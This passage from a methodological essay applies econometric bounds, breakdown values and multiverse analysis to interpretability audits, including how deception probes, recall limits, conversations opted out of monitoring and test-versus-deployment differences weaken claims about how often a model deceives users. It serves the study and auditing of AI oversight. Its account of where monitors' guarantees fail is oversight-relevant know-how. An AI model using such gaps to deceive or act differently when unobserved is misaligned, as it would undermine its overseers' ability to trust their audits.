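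To help readers judge whether such a hidden cause is plausible, the tutorial compares it with gender, which was observed. Attackers singled out women, and gender also predicts attitudes to peace. A hidden cause as strong as gender would lower the estimate from 0.097 to 0.075, and one three times as strong would lower it to 0.03, which is no longer statistically significant.

### Starting from the conclusion

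Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, consider an analyst who knows that at most a share $\lambda$ of records are wrong, but not which ones. If $Q(A)$ is the share of records with some property $A$, the true share $P(A)$ satisfies

$$Q(A) - \lambda \;\le\; P(A) \;\le\; Q(A) + \lambda,$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The range is twice as wide as it would be with the same share of missing labels, because a wrong record can either hide a real case or add a false one.

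According to US Census figures for 1989, 51.5% of households had an income below $30,000. The Census Bureau had filled in missing income data for up to 12.1% of households, so the true share is between 39.4% and 63.6%. The claim that at least 40% of households were below $30,000 has a breakdown value of 11.5%, meaning that it follows only if the Bureau filled in data for at most 11.5% of households. The share could be as high as 12.1%, so the claim doesn't follow. If the households with missing data had the same income distribution as the others, the range would be 44.8% to 58.6% and the claim would follow.

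Horowitz and Manski use "breakdown" slightly differently, to mean the error share at which a bound reaches the edge of its possible range (48.5% in this example). Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that support it. When two assumptions can fail, the breakdown value becomes a curve called the breakdown frontier. The conclusion holds for every combination of failures below the curve, and the area under it shrinks as the conclusion gets stronger. The frontier is point-identified even when the estimand isn't, so analysts can compute an ordinary sampling interval for it.

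### How much recall a claim about prevalence needs

Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to stress-test at least one core assumption and state how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail. Nobody appears to have published numerical sensitivity parameters for this, so the ones below, for recall, deployment inputs and tolerance, are illustrations.

Suppose a deception probe flags 3% of conversations with a false positive rate of 0.5%, and an auditor wants to report that the model is deceptive in fewer than 5% of them. By the prevalence formula, this requires

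$$\frac{0.03 - 0.005}{r - 0.005} < 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r > 0.505.$$

The claim holds only if recall exceeds 50.5%. Showing this can be easier than measuring recall accurately. If the auditor has five genuine and representative examples of deception and the probe catches all five, that is enough at the 95% level, since a probe with a recall of 50.5% would do so only about 3% of the time. (Finding five such examples may be the hard part.)

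If the false positive rate $f$ is also uncertain, the breakdown frontier is the straight line $r = 0.6 - 19f$:

| False positive rate | Recall needed for "below 5%" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 50.5% |
| 1% | 41% |
| 1.5% | 31.5% |

More false positives make the claim easier to support, because they account for more of the flags. Even so, the 41% in the third row is more than twice the probe's recall in *AgentDecept*, which was 18.9% on outright false claims at a false positive rate of 1% per turn.

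The claim that the model is deceptive in at least 1% of conversations doesn't depend on recall, and fails only if the false positive rate could exceed about 2%. An auditor can therefore support it without any confirmed examples of deception, if they have enough honest conversations to measure the false positive rate.

### When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs in an auditor's tests and $Q$ their distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of inputs $A$:

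$$d = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Horowitz and Manski's inequality limits the same quantity to $\lambda$. For any score $Y$ between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[Y] - \mathbb{E}_Q[Y]\big| \le d.$$

If $d$ is 0.1, turning 100 prompts that are representative of the tests into 100 that are representative of deployment takes 10 replacements. Each replacement can lower the total score by at most 1, so the average falls by at most 0.1. A circuit with a fidelity of 0.97 in tests is therefore guaranteed only 0.87 in deployment. The claim that fidelity is at least 0.90 in deployment has a breakdown value of $d = 0.07$.

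The bound of 0.87 is sharp if the auditor knows only the average test score and the value of $d$, because the 10 prompts that drop out could all have scored 1 and the 10 new ones could all score 0. Knowing more can raise the bound. If every test prompt scored 0.97, each prompt that drops out takes only 0.97 from the total, so the bound is 0.873. If instead no deployment prompt can score below 0.6, the bound is 0.93.

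Suppose instead that deployment contains only prompts that the auditor tested, in different proportions. The bound is still 0.87 if any of them scored 0, because all the extra weight could fall on that one. But if no prompt is more than twice as common in deployment as in the tests, the average shortfall of 0.03 can at most double, so fidelity is at least 0.94. *Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (2022) shows that the marginal sensitivity model amounts to a similar limit on reweighting. Reweighting can't represent new kinds of prompts, however, and these are often what an auditor is worried about.

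Auditors will usually find it hard to put an upper limit on $d$. A lower limit is easier, because $d$ is at least the recall minus the false positive rate of any classifier that distinguishes test prompts from deployment prompts. For example, the best probes in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* exceeded an AUROC of 0.7, which implies that $d$ is at least about 0.23. If a circuit scored 0.97 on that study's benchmark prompts, the bound could guarantee a score of no more than about 0.74 on the real chats. A better classifier might find further differences and lower the guarantee again.

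Many of these differences may not matter. If every deployment prompt carried a date stamp and no test prompt did, $d$ would be 1 and the guarantee would be zero, even if the stamp had no effect on the circuit's fidelity. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) avoids this problem when applying a trial's result to another population. Its robustness value depends on the product of how well a hidden characteristic predicts who is in the trial and how well it predicts the size of the effect. If either is zero, the hidden characteristic causes no bias. An auditor could use the same idea by checking, for instance, whether prompt length differs between tests and deployment and whether fidelity varies with it.

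The total variation bound also applies to interventions. In Asiaee's digit classifier, the milder and stronger swaps overwrote such different numbers of units that $d$ is practically 1, so fidelity under one guarantees nothing about fidelity under the other.

### Admitting slightly worse explanations

Searches rarely return explanations that fit perfectly, so the analyst has to decide how much worse than the best an explanation can be and still count. Model class reliance has such a tolerance built in. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, start with a measure of how much a prediction model $f$ relies on a variable. They swap the variable's values between people and divide the model's expected error after the swap by its ordinary error:

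$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the error. They then collect the set $S$ of all models in a class whose error is at most $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model $g$, and report the lowest and highest reliance among them:

$$S = \{f : e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(g) \le \epsilon\}, \qquad \min_{f\in S} MR(f) \;\text{ to }\; \max_{f\in S} MR(f).$$

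Fisher and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, proprietary software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. They couldn't inspect the software, but they had its scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted their own models to predict those scores. They set $\epsilon$ to about 10% of the error.

| Variables | Reliance of the reference model | Range over near-best models | Range with sampling error |
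|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The range shows that a model could predict the scores about as well as the reference model while relying considerably more on race and sex, though still less than any near-best model relies on the other three variables. An analyst with only the reference model might report that race and sex hardly matter. When sampling error is included, the ranges for the two groups of variables overlap slightly. To apply the result to COMPAS itself, Fisher and colleagues also have to assume that their class of models contains a near-best model that relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS does.

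For circuits, we can replace the models with explanations of a single network, and the prediction error with the error $L_\mu$ from the interpretability task. In the two-pathway network with $p = 1/2$ and all five queries, circuit $\{A,B\}$ has an error of 0, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ each have an error of 0.2, and the empty circuit has an error of 0.7.

| Tolerance | Circuits admitted | "$A$ is in the circuit" | "At least one of $A$ and $B$ is in the circuit" |
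|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | $\{A,B\}$ | Holds | Holds |
| 0.2 to just below 0.7 | $\{A,B\}$, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ | Fails | Holds |
| 0.7 or more | All four | Fails | Fails |

The set grows in jumps. The breakdown value of "$A$ is in the circuit" is 0.2, because $\{B\}$ joins the set at that point. The weaker claim holds up to 0.7.

Asiaee's five circuits for the name-prediction task give a more realistic case. Their scores ranged from 0.959 to 0.972, so a tolerance of 0.013 admits all five, which range in size from 3 to 13 heads. Sampling error sets a practical lower limit on the tolerance. Each score was uncertain by about 0.005 either way, so a tolerance of 0.002 would select circuits partly by luck.

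We can list every circuit in the two-pathway network, but a search of a language model might miss the explanation that breaks a claim at the smallest tolerance. A breakdown value from a search is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and the claim may be less robust than it looks. Computing the range exactly is also difficult, and Fisher and colleagues left it as an open problem for classes of neural networks.

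### Whether the range is just another assumption

A sceptic might say that this replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because an auditor may have no better reason to assume that $d$ is at most 0.1 than to assume that it is 0.

Horowitz and Manski consider the objection that reporting a single number at least avoids committing to an error rate. They reply that without a limit on the error rate, nobody can say how far off that number might be. Breakdown values also remove the need to choose a range. An auditor can report that the claim "below 5%" holds only if the probe's recall is above 50.5%. A reader who thinks the probe catches 70% of deception can then accept the claim, while one who thinks it catches 30% can reject it.

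This reply works only if readers can judge the parameter. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) calls judging the plausibility of a violation one of the most challenging parts of sensitivity analysis. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) reanalyses an economic study and finds that the results for people's behaviour are clearly robust, but whether the results for questionnaire answers count as robust depends more on the reader's own cutoff.

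Comparisons with observed variables are of limited help. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a common warning that observed variables needn't be a guide to unobserved ones. The choice of benchmark also matters. In the Darfur study, the effect stays positive with a hidden cause three times as strong as gender, but changes sign with one only a fifth as strong as the refugee's home village. Cinelli and colleagues argue that no unmeasured cause is likely to be even a fifth as strong as village. That judgement about Darfur is reasonable, but it can't be derived from the formula.

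Analysts can also choose a parameter or a conclusion that makes the result look robust. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) states that there are infinitely many possible robustness checks and proposes formal criteria for narrowing them down. Even weakening a conclusion from "below 5%" to "below 6%" lowers the required recall from 50.5% to about 42%. The best protection is to fix both the conclusion and the parameter before the analysis. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, fixed numerical thresholds in advance so that nobody could quietly weaken a claim after it failed.

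Recall is probably the easiest of the three interpretability parameters for a reader to judge, because published probes provide some comparison. Few readers know whether the distance between test and deployment prompts is closer to 0.05 or 0.5. An auditor who reports a breakdown value of 0.07 for that distance should add a benchmark, such as how well a classifier can distinguish one month's deployment prompts from the next month's. If the two months' prompts are more than 0.07 apart, ordinary changes in how people use the model could be enough to make the claim fail.

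## How much findings move when defensible settings change

A sensitivity parameter suits an assumption that can fail by degrees. Many choices in a circuit study, such as the type of ablation and how to score the circuit, are between discrete options, several of which have support in published work. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of these options and shows how the conclusion varies. In *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, Short et al. (2026) warn that an effect may not replicate if it changes between defensible analyses, and that running only one analysis leaves the others unreported.

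Mahale ran a preregistered multiverse analysis of the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small. The study crosses seven choices, including the type of ablation, the evaluation metric and the random seed, and takes every option from a published implementation. A fixed program turns each circuit into a short claim about its size and which layers perform the task, of the kind a company might put in the technical documentation that EU rules require. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a claim.

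The flip rate $F$ is the share of pairs of analyses that give different claims. If $N$ analyses produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose five of ten analyses point to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle ones. Of the 45 possible pairs of analyses, ten agree on "early", three on "late" and one on "middle". The other 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 69%.

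The flip rate for Mahale's 7,561 claims is 73.2%. The most common claim accounts for 41.1% of them, and it contradicts the second most common claim about whether the early or late layers are responsible. The evaluation metric is the most influential single choice, but even when everyone uses the same metric, the flip rate is still 59.4%.

### How much of this is circuit size

Each claim mentions the size of the circuit, so two analyses can disagree simply because they ended up with different numbers of connections. When Mahale removes size from the claim and compares only circuits of equal size, the flip rate drops to 27.1%. The results for each size look like this:

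| Connections in the circuit | Analyses | Flip rate | Flip rate for random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% is an average over pairs of equal size. Without the last two rows, it would be about 45%. The perfect agreement in those rows probably comes from the size of the circuits rather than anything specific to GPT-2, because random circuits of that size also agree perfectly. Several thousand connections scattered over the network will always touch the layers in much the same proportions.

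The circuits that the searches found agree with each other more than random circuits do at sizes up to 200 connections, but less at sizes between 500 and 2,000. If we weight the sizes as before, random circuits disagree in about 42% of pairs, compared with 27% for those the searches found. So the searches pick up something that random selection doesn't, at least among small circuits. A low flip rate is not a merit in itself, since random circuits with 1,000 connections have a flip rate of zero in the table.

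Mahale discarded 52.3% of the combinations because they didn't produce a claim, and some evaluation metrics lost many more than others. A different mix of remaining combinations would give a different flip rate. The grid is also limited to the options in one software library, and one of that library's seven search objectives doesn't run on this task. Mahale treats the 73.2% as a lower bound for the field because the library leaves out some defensible options, but this omission doesn't establish a lower bound, since the flip rate would fall if most of the extra analyses gave the most common claim.

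The study covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160m with 924 combinations, but as of December 2026 no results appear to have come out.

### A test for whether a claim is stable enough to file

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when a company may file such a claim. The company lists the choices a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into claims. It then runs the grid and computes $\pi^*$, the share of analyses that give the commonest claim. The claim passes at tolerance $\alpha$ if

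$$\pi^* \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For example, at a tolerance of 10%, nine in ten analyses must agree. The company also reports the flip rate, how many analyses each option lost, and a breakdown of any pooled figure.

With $\pi^*$ at 41.1%, the GPT-2 claim passes only if the regulator tolerates 59% disagreement. Repairing the 8,279 failed analyses that were discarded would not be enough to make it pass, because even if every one gave the most common claim, that claim would cover only 72% of the grid.

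The rule spares the regulator from deciding which settings are right, but $\pi^*$ depends on how many versions of each option the company lists in the grid. Suppose four analyses credit the early layers and six the late ones. If the four use a popular metric with two near-identical published variants, adding those variants gives twelve for "early" and six for "late". The most common claim has changed from "late" to "early", although nobody has learned anything about the network. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss a related mistake that Hall and colleagues named the "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the result most analyses return is the one most likely to be true. They describe the alternative of treating any result of a justified analysis as possible, however rare it is. Under that alternative, a single sound analysis in favour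 of the late layers is enough to leave the question open.

A claim can also pass for bad reasons. At a fixed size of 1,000 connections or more, the claim from random circuits would pass at any tolerance. Comparing $\pi^*$ with its value for random circuits of the same size would catch this.

### Choices that change the score

Circuit results were already known to be sensitive to settings. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in an ablation test, such as whether to disable whole components or single connections, and at which positions in the text. They compared seven published studies and found that no two made all six choices the same way.

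Miller and colleagues then retested the best-known circuit for the name-prediction task. Earlier researchers had found this circuit by hand and reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Under other reasonable settings, Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0%.

The result even depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model prefers the right name by 4 units on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 2 on both. Averaging the preferences first shows the circuit recovering 80% of the model's preference. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Prompts on which the model has almost no preference can produce enormous percentages, and on a few prompts the circuit's score was in the tens of thousands.

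Miller and colleagues argue that many of these disagreements aren't errors. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, but zeroing it destroys the information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under the zeroing test. Earlier researchers had run three search algorithms with the replacement test, compared the results with the circuit for the zeroing test, and concluded that the algorithms had partly failed. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts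 isn't defined until someone states the ablation and the metric.

### Choices that shouldn't matter

Drawing a new sample of prompts doesn't change the question, so the circuit ought to stay roughly the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B by resampling each dataset 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. On average, two circuits shared 56% of their combined connections. If the two are the same size, each shares about 72% of its connections with the other.

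Overlap was higher with new datasets from the same generator (79%) and with paraphrased prompts (80%). Oddly, resampling the old prompts changed the circuit more than replacing them did. However, the three figures aren't strictly comparable, because the team didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

They trace the instability to single connections. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of switching a connection varies from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. For the fast approximation that most searches use, the standard deviation is often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces a standard deviation of half the mean to an error of only 5% in the average. But even small errors can change which connections the search keeps, because they can push those near the cut-off either way.

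Changing the search settings had a larger effect than resampling. On the name-prediction task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one setting returned a circuit of nine connections and another returned a circuit of six, and the two shared only one connection. But all seven circuits for that task gave a different answer from the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Bad circuits can differ for many reasons, so the difference between these two is weak evidence that several good explanations exist.

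Méloux and colleagues note that we would expect instability if the circuit isn't identified, but that limited data or a crude approximation could also cause it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap under resampling is above 0.8.

### Whether different circuits are different mechanisms

If two circuits carry out the same computation, it may not matter much that their connections differ. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads a series of random words, some filler, and the start of the series again, and has to produce the next word. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five word sets (four bands from rare to common and a mixture of all four), and three separate samples of words from each set.

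In the largest model, circuits for different bands shared 37% of their combined connections, and circuits for the same band shared only 39%, so nearly all the variation came from rerunning the search on new words. The researchers then took the connections that all five conditions shared, added the ones unique to a single band, and tested the result on every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as the band they came from. In every model but the smallest, the connections that at least three of the five conditions shared did practically as well as the full circuits.

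They also checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models again found that circuits transferred well between bands.

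Mahale's results point the other way. If circuits from different settings were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right. Two of Mahale's circuits agree on this for 60% of prompts on average. Cohen's kappa compares such agreement with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Here it is 0.015, which puts chance agreement at just under 60%. Mahale concludes that the circuits aren't one mechanism under different descriptions.

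Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agree on 78% to 93% of examples. In the four larger models, their circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average. Circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were independent. The agreement figure therefore adds almost nothing to their case, which has to rest on the transfer tests.

Kappa isn't a good test of the question either. When two circuits are both usually right, kappa depends on whether their occasional failures coincide. Those failures can differ even if the circuits work the same way, just as two pupils who both use long division can make mistakes on different sums. When circuits are usually wrong, there is no shared success to explain. In Mahale's study, accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%. The smallest circuits did about as well as picking one of the two names at random,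 and a third of the circuits had only ten connections.

The two studies also vary different things. Makou and colleagues mostly changed the words and kept the settings fixed, so their results can't establish that circuits found under different settings are equivalent. One of their checks suggests these circuits often aren't. When they switched search methods but kept the same number of connections, accuracy in the largest model fell from 88% to 2%.

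On this evidence, reruns of one method on similar data often seem to recover different parts of the same mechanism. We don't know whether this holds across methods. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's accurate circuits, say those above 90%, could test this, but nobody appears to have done so. Whatever the result, neither of the two most common claims would be safe to report. If one mechanism runs from the early layers to the late ones, each claim describes only part of it, and if there are two mechanisms, each claim leaves one out.

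### Why a range across settings is not an identified set

An identified set is defined for one question under one set of assumptions. The range of answers from a multiverse analysis can be wider or narrower than that set, as the toy networks show.

In the network $Y = X \land C$, where $C$ is constant, an analyst who replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros has to include $C$, while one who replaces it with averages can leave $C$ out. Combining their results into one range makes it look uncertain whether $C$ belongs, although the analysts are asking different questions and each question has a definite answer.

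Suppose every analyst of the two-pathway network starts with the whole network and tries to remove nodes in alphabetical order. They can remove $A$, because $B$ still supplies the output, but then they have to keep $B$. They therefore get $\{B\}$ with every metric, seed and dataset. The overlap is 100%, the flip rate is zero and the claim passes the filing test, although $\{A\}$ fits the behaviour equally well.

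In real studies the range is often too wide because the analyses address different questions. Rohrer and colleagues describe a published multiverse that seemed to show enormous uncertainty. When a critic specified one estimand, many of the analyses turned out to be unjustified, and those had produced much of the spread. In circuit studies, results can differ greatly depending on the question. Makou and colleagues tested the connections that all five conditions shared in their largest model. Accuracy was 12% with only those connections active, and about 97% when every other outgoing connection of the same components was also left on.

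Sampling error also widens the range. The random seed is one of the choices in Mahale's grid, so some pairs of analyses differ only by chance. More data would reduce that part of the disagreement.

Poor analyses are harder to deal with. A circuit that gets only half the prompts right isn't a candidate for the mechanism, so an analyst should set a minimum accuracy before comparing claims. Filtering on the usual faithfulness score may not be enough. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and Ye (2026) found that intervention-based tests can score one circuit above another of equal size that reproduces the model's behaviour better. They attribute this to ablation changing the conditions under which the remaining components operate.

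These precautions do not help find explanations that every search misses. Most published options are variations on a few methods, so thousands of combinations may all cover the same small subset of possible circuits.

A multiverse range shows which claims a competent analyst could have reported in good faith, and which choices decide between them. That is enough to refute a statement like "the circuit is in the early layers" when it comes from a single run. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that a smaller set of well-grounded analyses is often more informative than a massive multiverse. For circuits, such a set would hold the prompts, ablation and score fixed and vary only how the analyst searches for the circuit. Any circuits that then fit equally well belong to the identified set for that question and tolerance, and their spread is a lower bound on the set's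 size.

One comparison by Méloux and colleagues comes close to this. They ran five searches in the instruction-tuned Llama on the task of completing a date range with a later year than the one in the prompt. The searches used the same type of ablation and differed only in how they approximated and combined the effects of connections. Each of the five resulting circuits gave a different answer from the model on 20% of prompts. The reported overlaps imply that two of them, with 16 and 17 connections, share at most four. Before counting these two as rival explanations, an analyst should check how often an empty circuit differs from the model, because if that is also about 20% of prompts, neither circuit explains anything.

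## What an audit report should say

An auditor who has computed the right bounds can still mislead people by leaving out the assumptions behind them. Lin and Liu propose a rule to prevent this in interpretability papers that use causal language. They want conferences to add its five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
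2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the argument that leads from the experiment to the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

(In their opening statement they ask researchers to stress only one core assumption. The detailed version covers all of them, but accepts a sentence in place of a test.)

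Lin and Liu apply the rule to the circuit for name prediction in GPT-2 small that earlier researchers found by hand. Under the rule, the paper reporting that circuit would have to list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't switch on parallel pathways, and that the model's preference for the right name captures what matters. Lin and Liu complain that the circuit's discoverers never engaged with a concern about parallel pathways that other researchers raised, which is unfair because the concern was raised a year later. But the discoverers had themselves reported backup heads, which already cast doubt on the second assumption. A numbered list would have put that assumption next to the result that casts doubt on it, and this seems a better argument for the rule than the complaint.

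Sparse autoencoders provide another example. According to Lin and Liu, several prominent papers assumed without saying so that a learned dictionary recovers the model's own features. Later researchers found that about a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The earlier papers had no list of assumptions that readers could use to work out which claims to reconsider.

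### What papers disclose now

In Lin and Liu's first audit, one coder examined ten papers:

| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly and 8 by implication, none with an identification strategy |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | None in a dedicated section, 6 partly, 4 not at all |
| Does the paper try to falsify its claim? | None with a direct test, 3 with a partial sensitivity analysis, 7 not at all |
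| Does a score such as faithfulness stand in for an identification argument? | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

The two papers in the last row that kept scores and identification apart are both critiques of existing methods.

For the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They found no dedicated sections, which is unsurprising because they worked from little more than the abstracts. Either 19 or 26 of the papers used a score in place of an identification argument, depending on how the coders' disagreements are settled. The coders agreed on how much each paper disclosed in only 57% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. When another coder repeated the disclosure coding, the kappa against the settled codes was 0.08.

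Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because a clearly stated assumption would be easy to spot. It could also mean that their coding rules are vague. They selected the papers deliberately and don't present the counts as estimates for the whole field. They also coded no economics papers, so the audits don't show that economists do better. Listing assumptions is worthwhile regardless, since readers can't judge an assumption they don't know about.

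### Null tests, scope and later corrections

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers specify the interpretability task, report the error of the best explanation, and say whether the evidence identifies a single explanation or only a class of them. They should also quantify the uncertainty, test the finding against a null, and state which alternatives remain open. They don't need to use the formal notation as long as they could say what the queries, admissible explanations and error measure are.

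A null is a version of the network or the data from which the analyst has removed whatever the finding is supposed to be about. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have found a pattern in any data. Resetting one block of layers tests whether those layers' training matters. Neither test takes much compute, since 20 random versions allow a p-value as low as 1/21, or about 0.048, which is enough for the usual 5% threshold. The analyst can also reuse stored activations when resampling the prompts.

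*Dead Salmons* suggests reporting a confidence set of explanations. An auditor should report the identified set and the sampling error separately, so that readers can see how much the confidence set would shrink with more prompts.

The workflow also lets researchers choose a task that favours the explanation they prefer, such as one with only five candidate circuits, as long as they report the choice.

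Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want review to continue after publication. Their main example is the two conflicting explanations of networks that combine permutations. They say Wu and colleagues later showed that both were partly right but not comparable, because the experimental methods differed. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform, which doesn't have users yet, for replications, negative results and comments. The community would develop auditing guidelines from these.

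One useful idea for auditors is a system that records which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refutes an assumption, the system lowers the rating of every claim that relies on it and alerts the people following those claims. A model may stay in use long after its audit, so the audit report needs some way to receive corrections, and numbering its assumptions is a first step.

Lan and colleagues also list checks that auditors could run, and warn against treating them as proof of quality. For example, one check requires every component of a circuit to be necessary, meaning that removing it makes the circuit worse. In the two-pathway network, with the ordinary faithfulness test as the score, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ each pass this check, but the correct circuit, $\{A,B\}$, fails because removing either node causes no errors. The check gives the right answer if the auditor scores circuits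 on all five queries instead.

### A template

The following entries combine these proposals with the bounds that an econometrician would report:

| Entry | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact quantity, including the inputs, any intervention and the score |
| Evidence | What the auditor measured and on how many cases, what access they had, and what they saw but can't publish |
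| Assumptions | A numbered list, most credible first, with a reason for each |
| Bounds or identified set | The result after each assumption, added in that order |
| Sampling interval | A separate range that allows for limited data |
| Breakdown value | How badly a key assumption can fail before the conclusion stops following |
| Next test | The experiment that would narrow the range most |

Readers can go through the assumptions in order, stop at the last one they believe, and use the bounds at that point. Ranking the assumptions takes judgement, and two auditors may disagree, so each assumption needs a reason. For a circuit, the bounds entry would list the components that appear in every explanation found and those that appear in only some, and describe the search. The evidence entry would include the share of defensible analyses that agree, which Mahale's filing test uses.

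Suppose an audit report contains this finding, with invented numbers: "Our deception probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and flagged only 2% of October's conversations. The model rarely deceives users." Here is the same finding in the template:

| Entry | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share of October's conversations in which the model told the user something that contradicts the log of its own actions |
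| Evidence | A random sample of 20,000 conversations. Customers had opted 2,000 of them out of monitoring. The probe flagged 360 of the other 18,000, or 2% |
| Assumption 1 | The probe's false positive rate is between 0.3% and 0.8%. It flagged 25 of 5,000 honest conversations from the same month |
| Assumption 2 | Its recall is between 40% and 90%. It caught 70% of staged examples, which may differ from real deception |
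| Assumption 3 | The model deceives users no more often in opted-out conversations than in the rest. We have no evidence on this |
| Bounds | 1.2% to 13.9% with assumptions 1 and 2, or 1.2% to 4.3% with all three |
| Sampling interval | 1.0% to 14.4% with assumptions 1 and 2 |
| Breakdown value | With assumptions 1 and 2, "below 5%" follows only if the model is deceptive in at most 11.5% of opted-out conversations |
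| Next test | Ask the customers who opted out to run the probe themselves and send us only the number of flags |

The AUROC has gone because the calculation doesn't use it. The prevalence formula gives 1.3% to 4.3% for the 18,000 monitored conversations. These are 90% of the sample, and the other 10% could contain no deception or nothing else, so the overall bounds are

$$0.9 \times 1.3\% \approx 1.2\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 4.3\% + 10\% \approx 13.9\%.$$

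The full list of bounds shows what each assumption contributes:

| What the reader accepts | Share of deceptive conversations |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the probe's error rates | 0% to 100% |
| Assumption 1 | 1.1% to 100% |
| Assumptions 1 and 2 | 1.2% to 13.9% |
| Assumptions 1, 2 and 3 | 1.2% to 4.3% |
| A recall of exactly 70%, a false positive rate of exactly 0.5%, and opted-out conversations like the rest | 2.2% |

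The original 2% is close to the last row, so the auditor may well have been right. But the original wording hid the fact that nobody had looked at a tenth of the conversations, and these account for most of the width. Sampling error adds at most half a point at either end. (That interval uses Imbens and Manski's multiplier of 1.645 and treats the limits on the error rates as fixed.)

The bounds also help the auditor choose the next test. Learning that recall is exactly 70% would narrow the range only to between 1.6% and 12.2%. If the customers who opted out reported that the probe flagged 2% of their conversations too, and the same limits on its error rates held there, the range would be 1.3% to 4.3%.

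Many people will read only one sentence of the report. It could be: "The model deceived users in between 1% and 14% of October's conversations, or at most about 4% if it was no worse with customers who opted out of monitoring."

### How people read a range

Manski calls stating conclusions with more certainty than the evidence allows "incredible certitude". *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (Manski, 2015) criticises government agencies for publishing single figures without measures of error, and separates three kinds of uncertainty. Later data will resolve the first kind, as when the US government revises its first estimate of economic growth. The second is permanent, as when households don't answer an income survey. The third concerns what the figure should measure, as with seasonal adjustments to employment. An interpretability audit can have all three kinds if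 it uses too few prompts, finds rival circuits that fit equally well, and doesn't define "importance".

Officials often reply that decision-makers want one number. Manski retells a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist offers President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson answers, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

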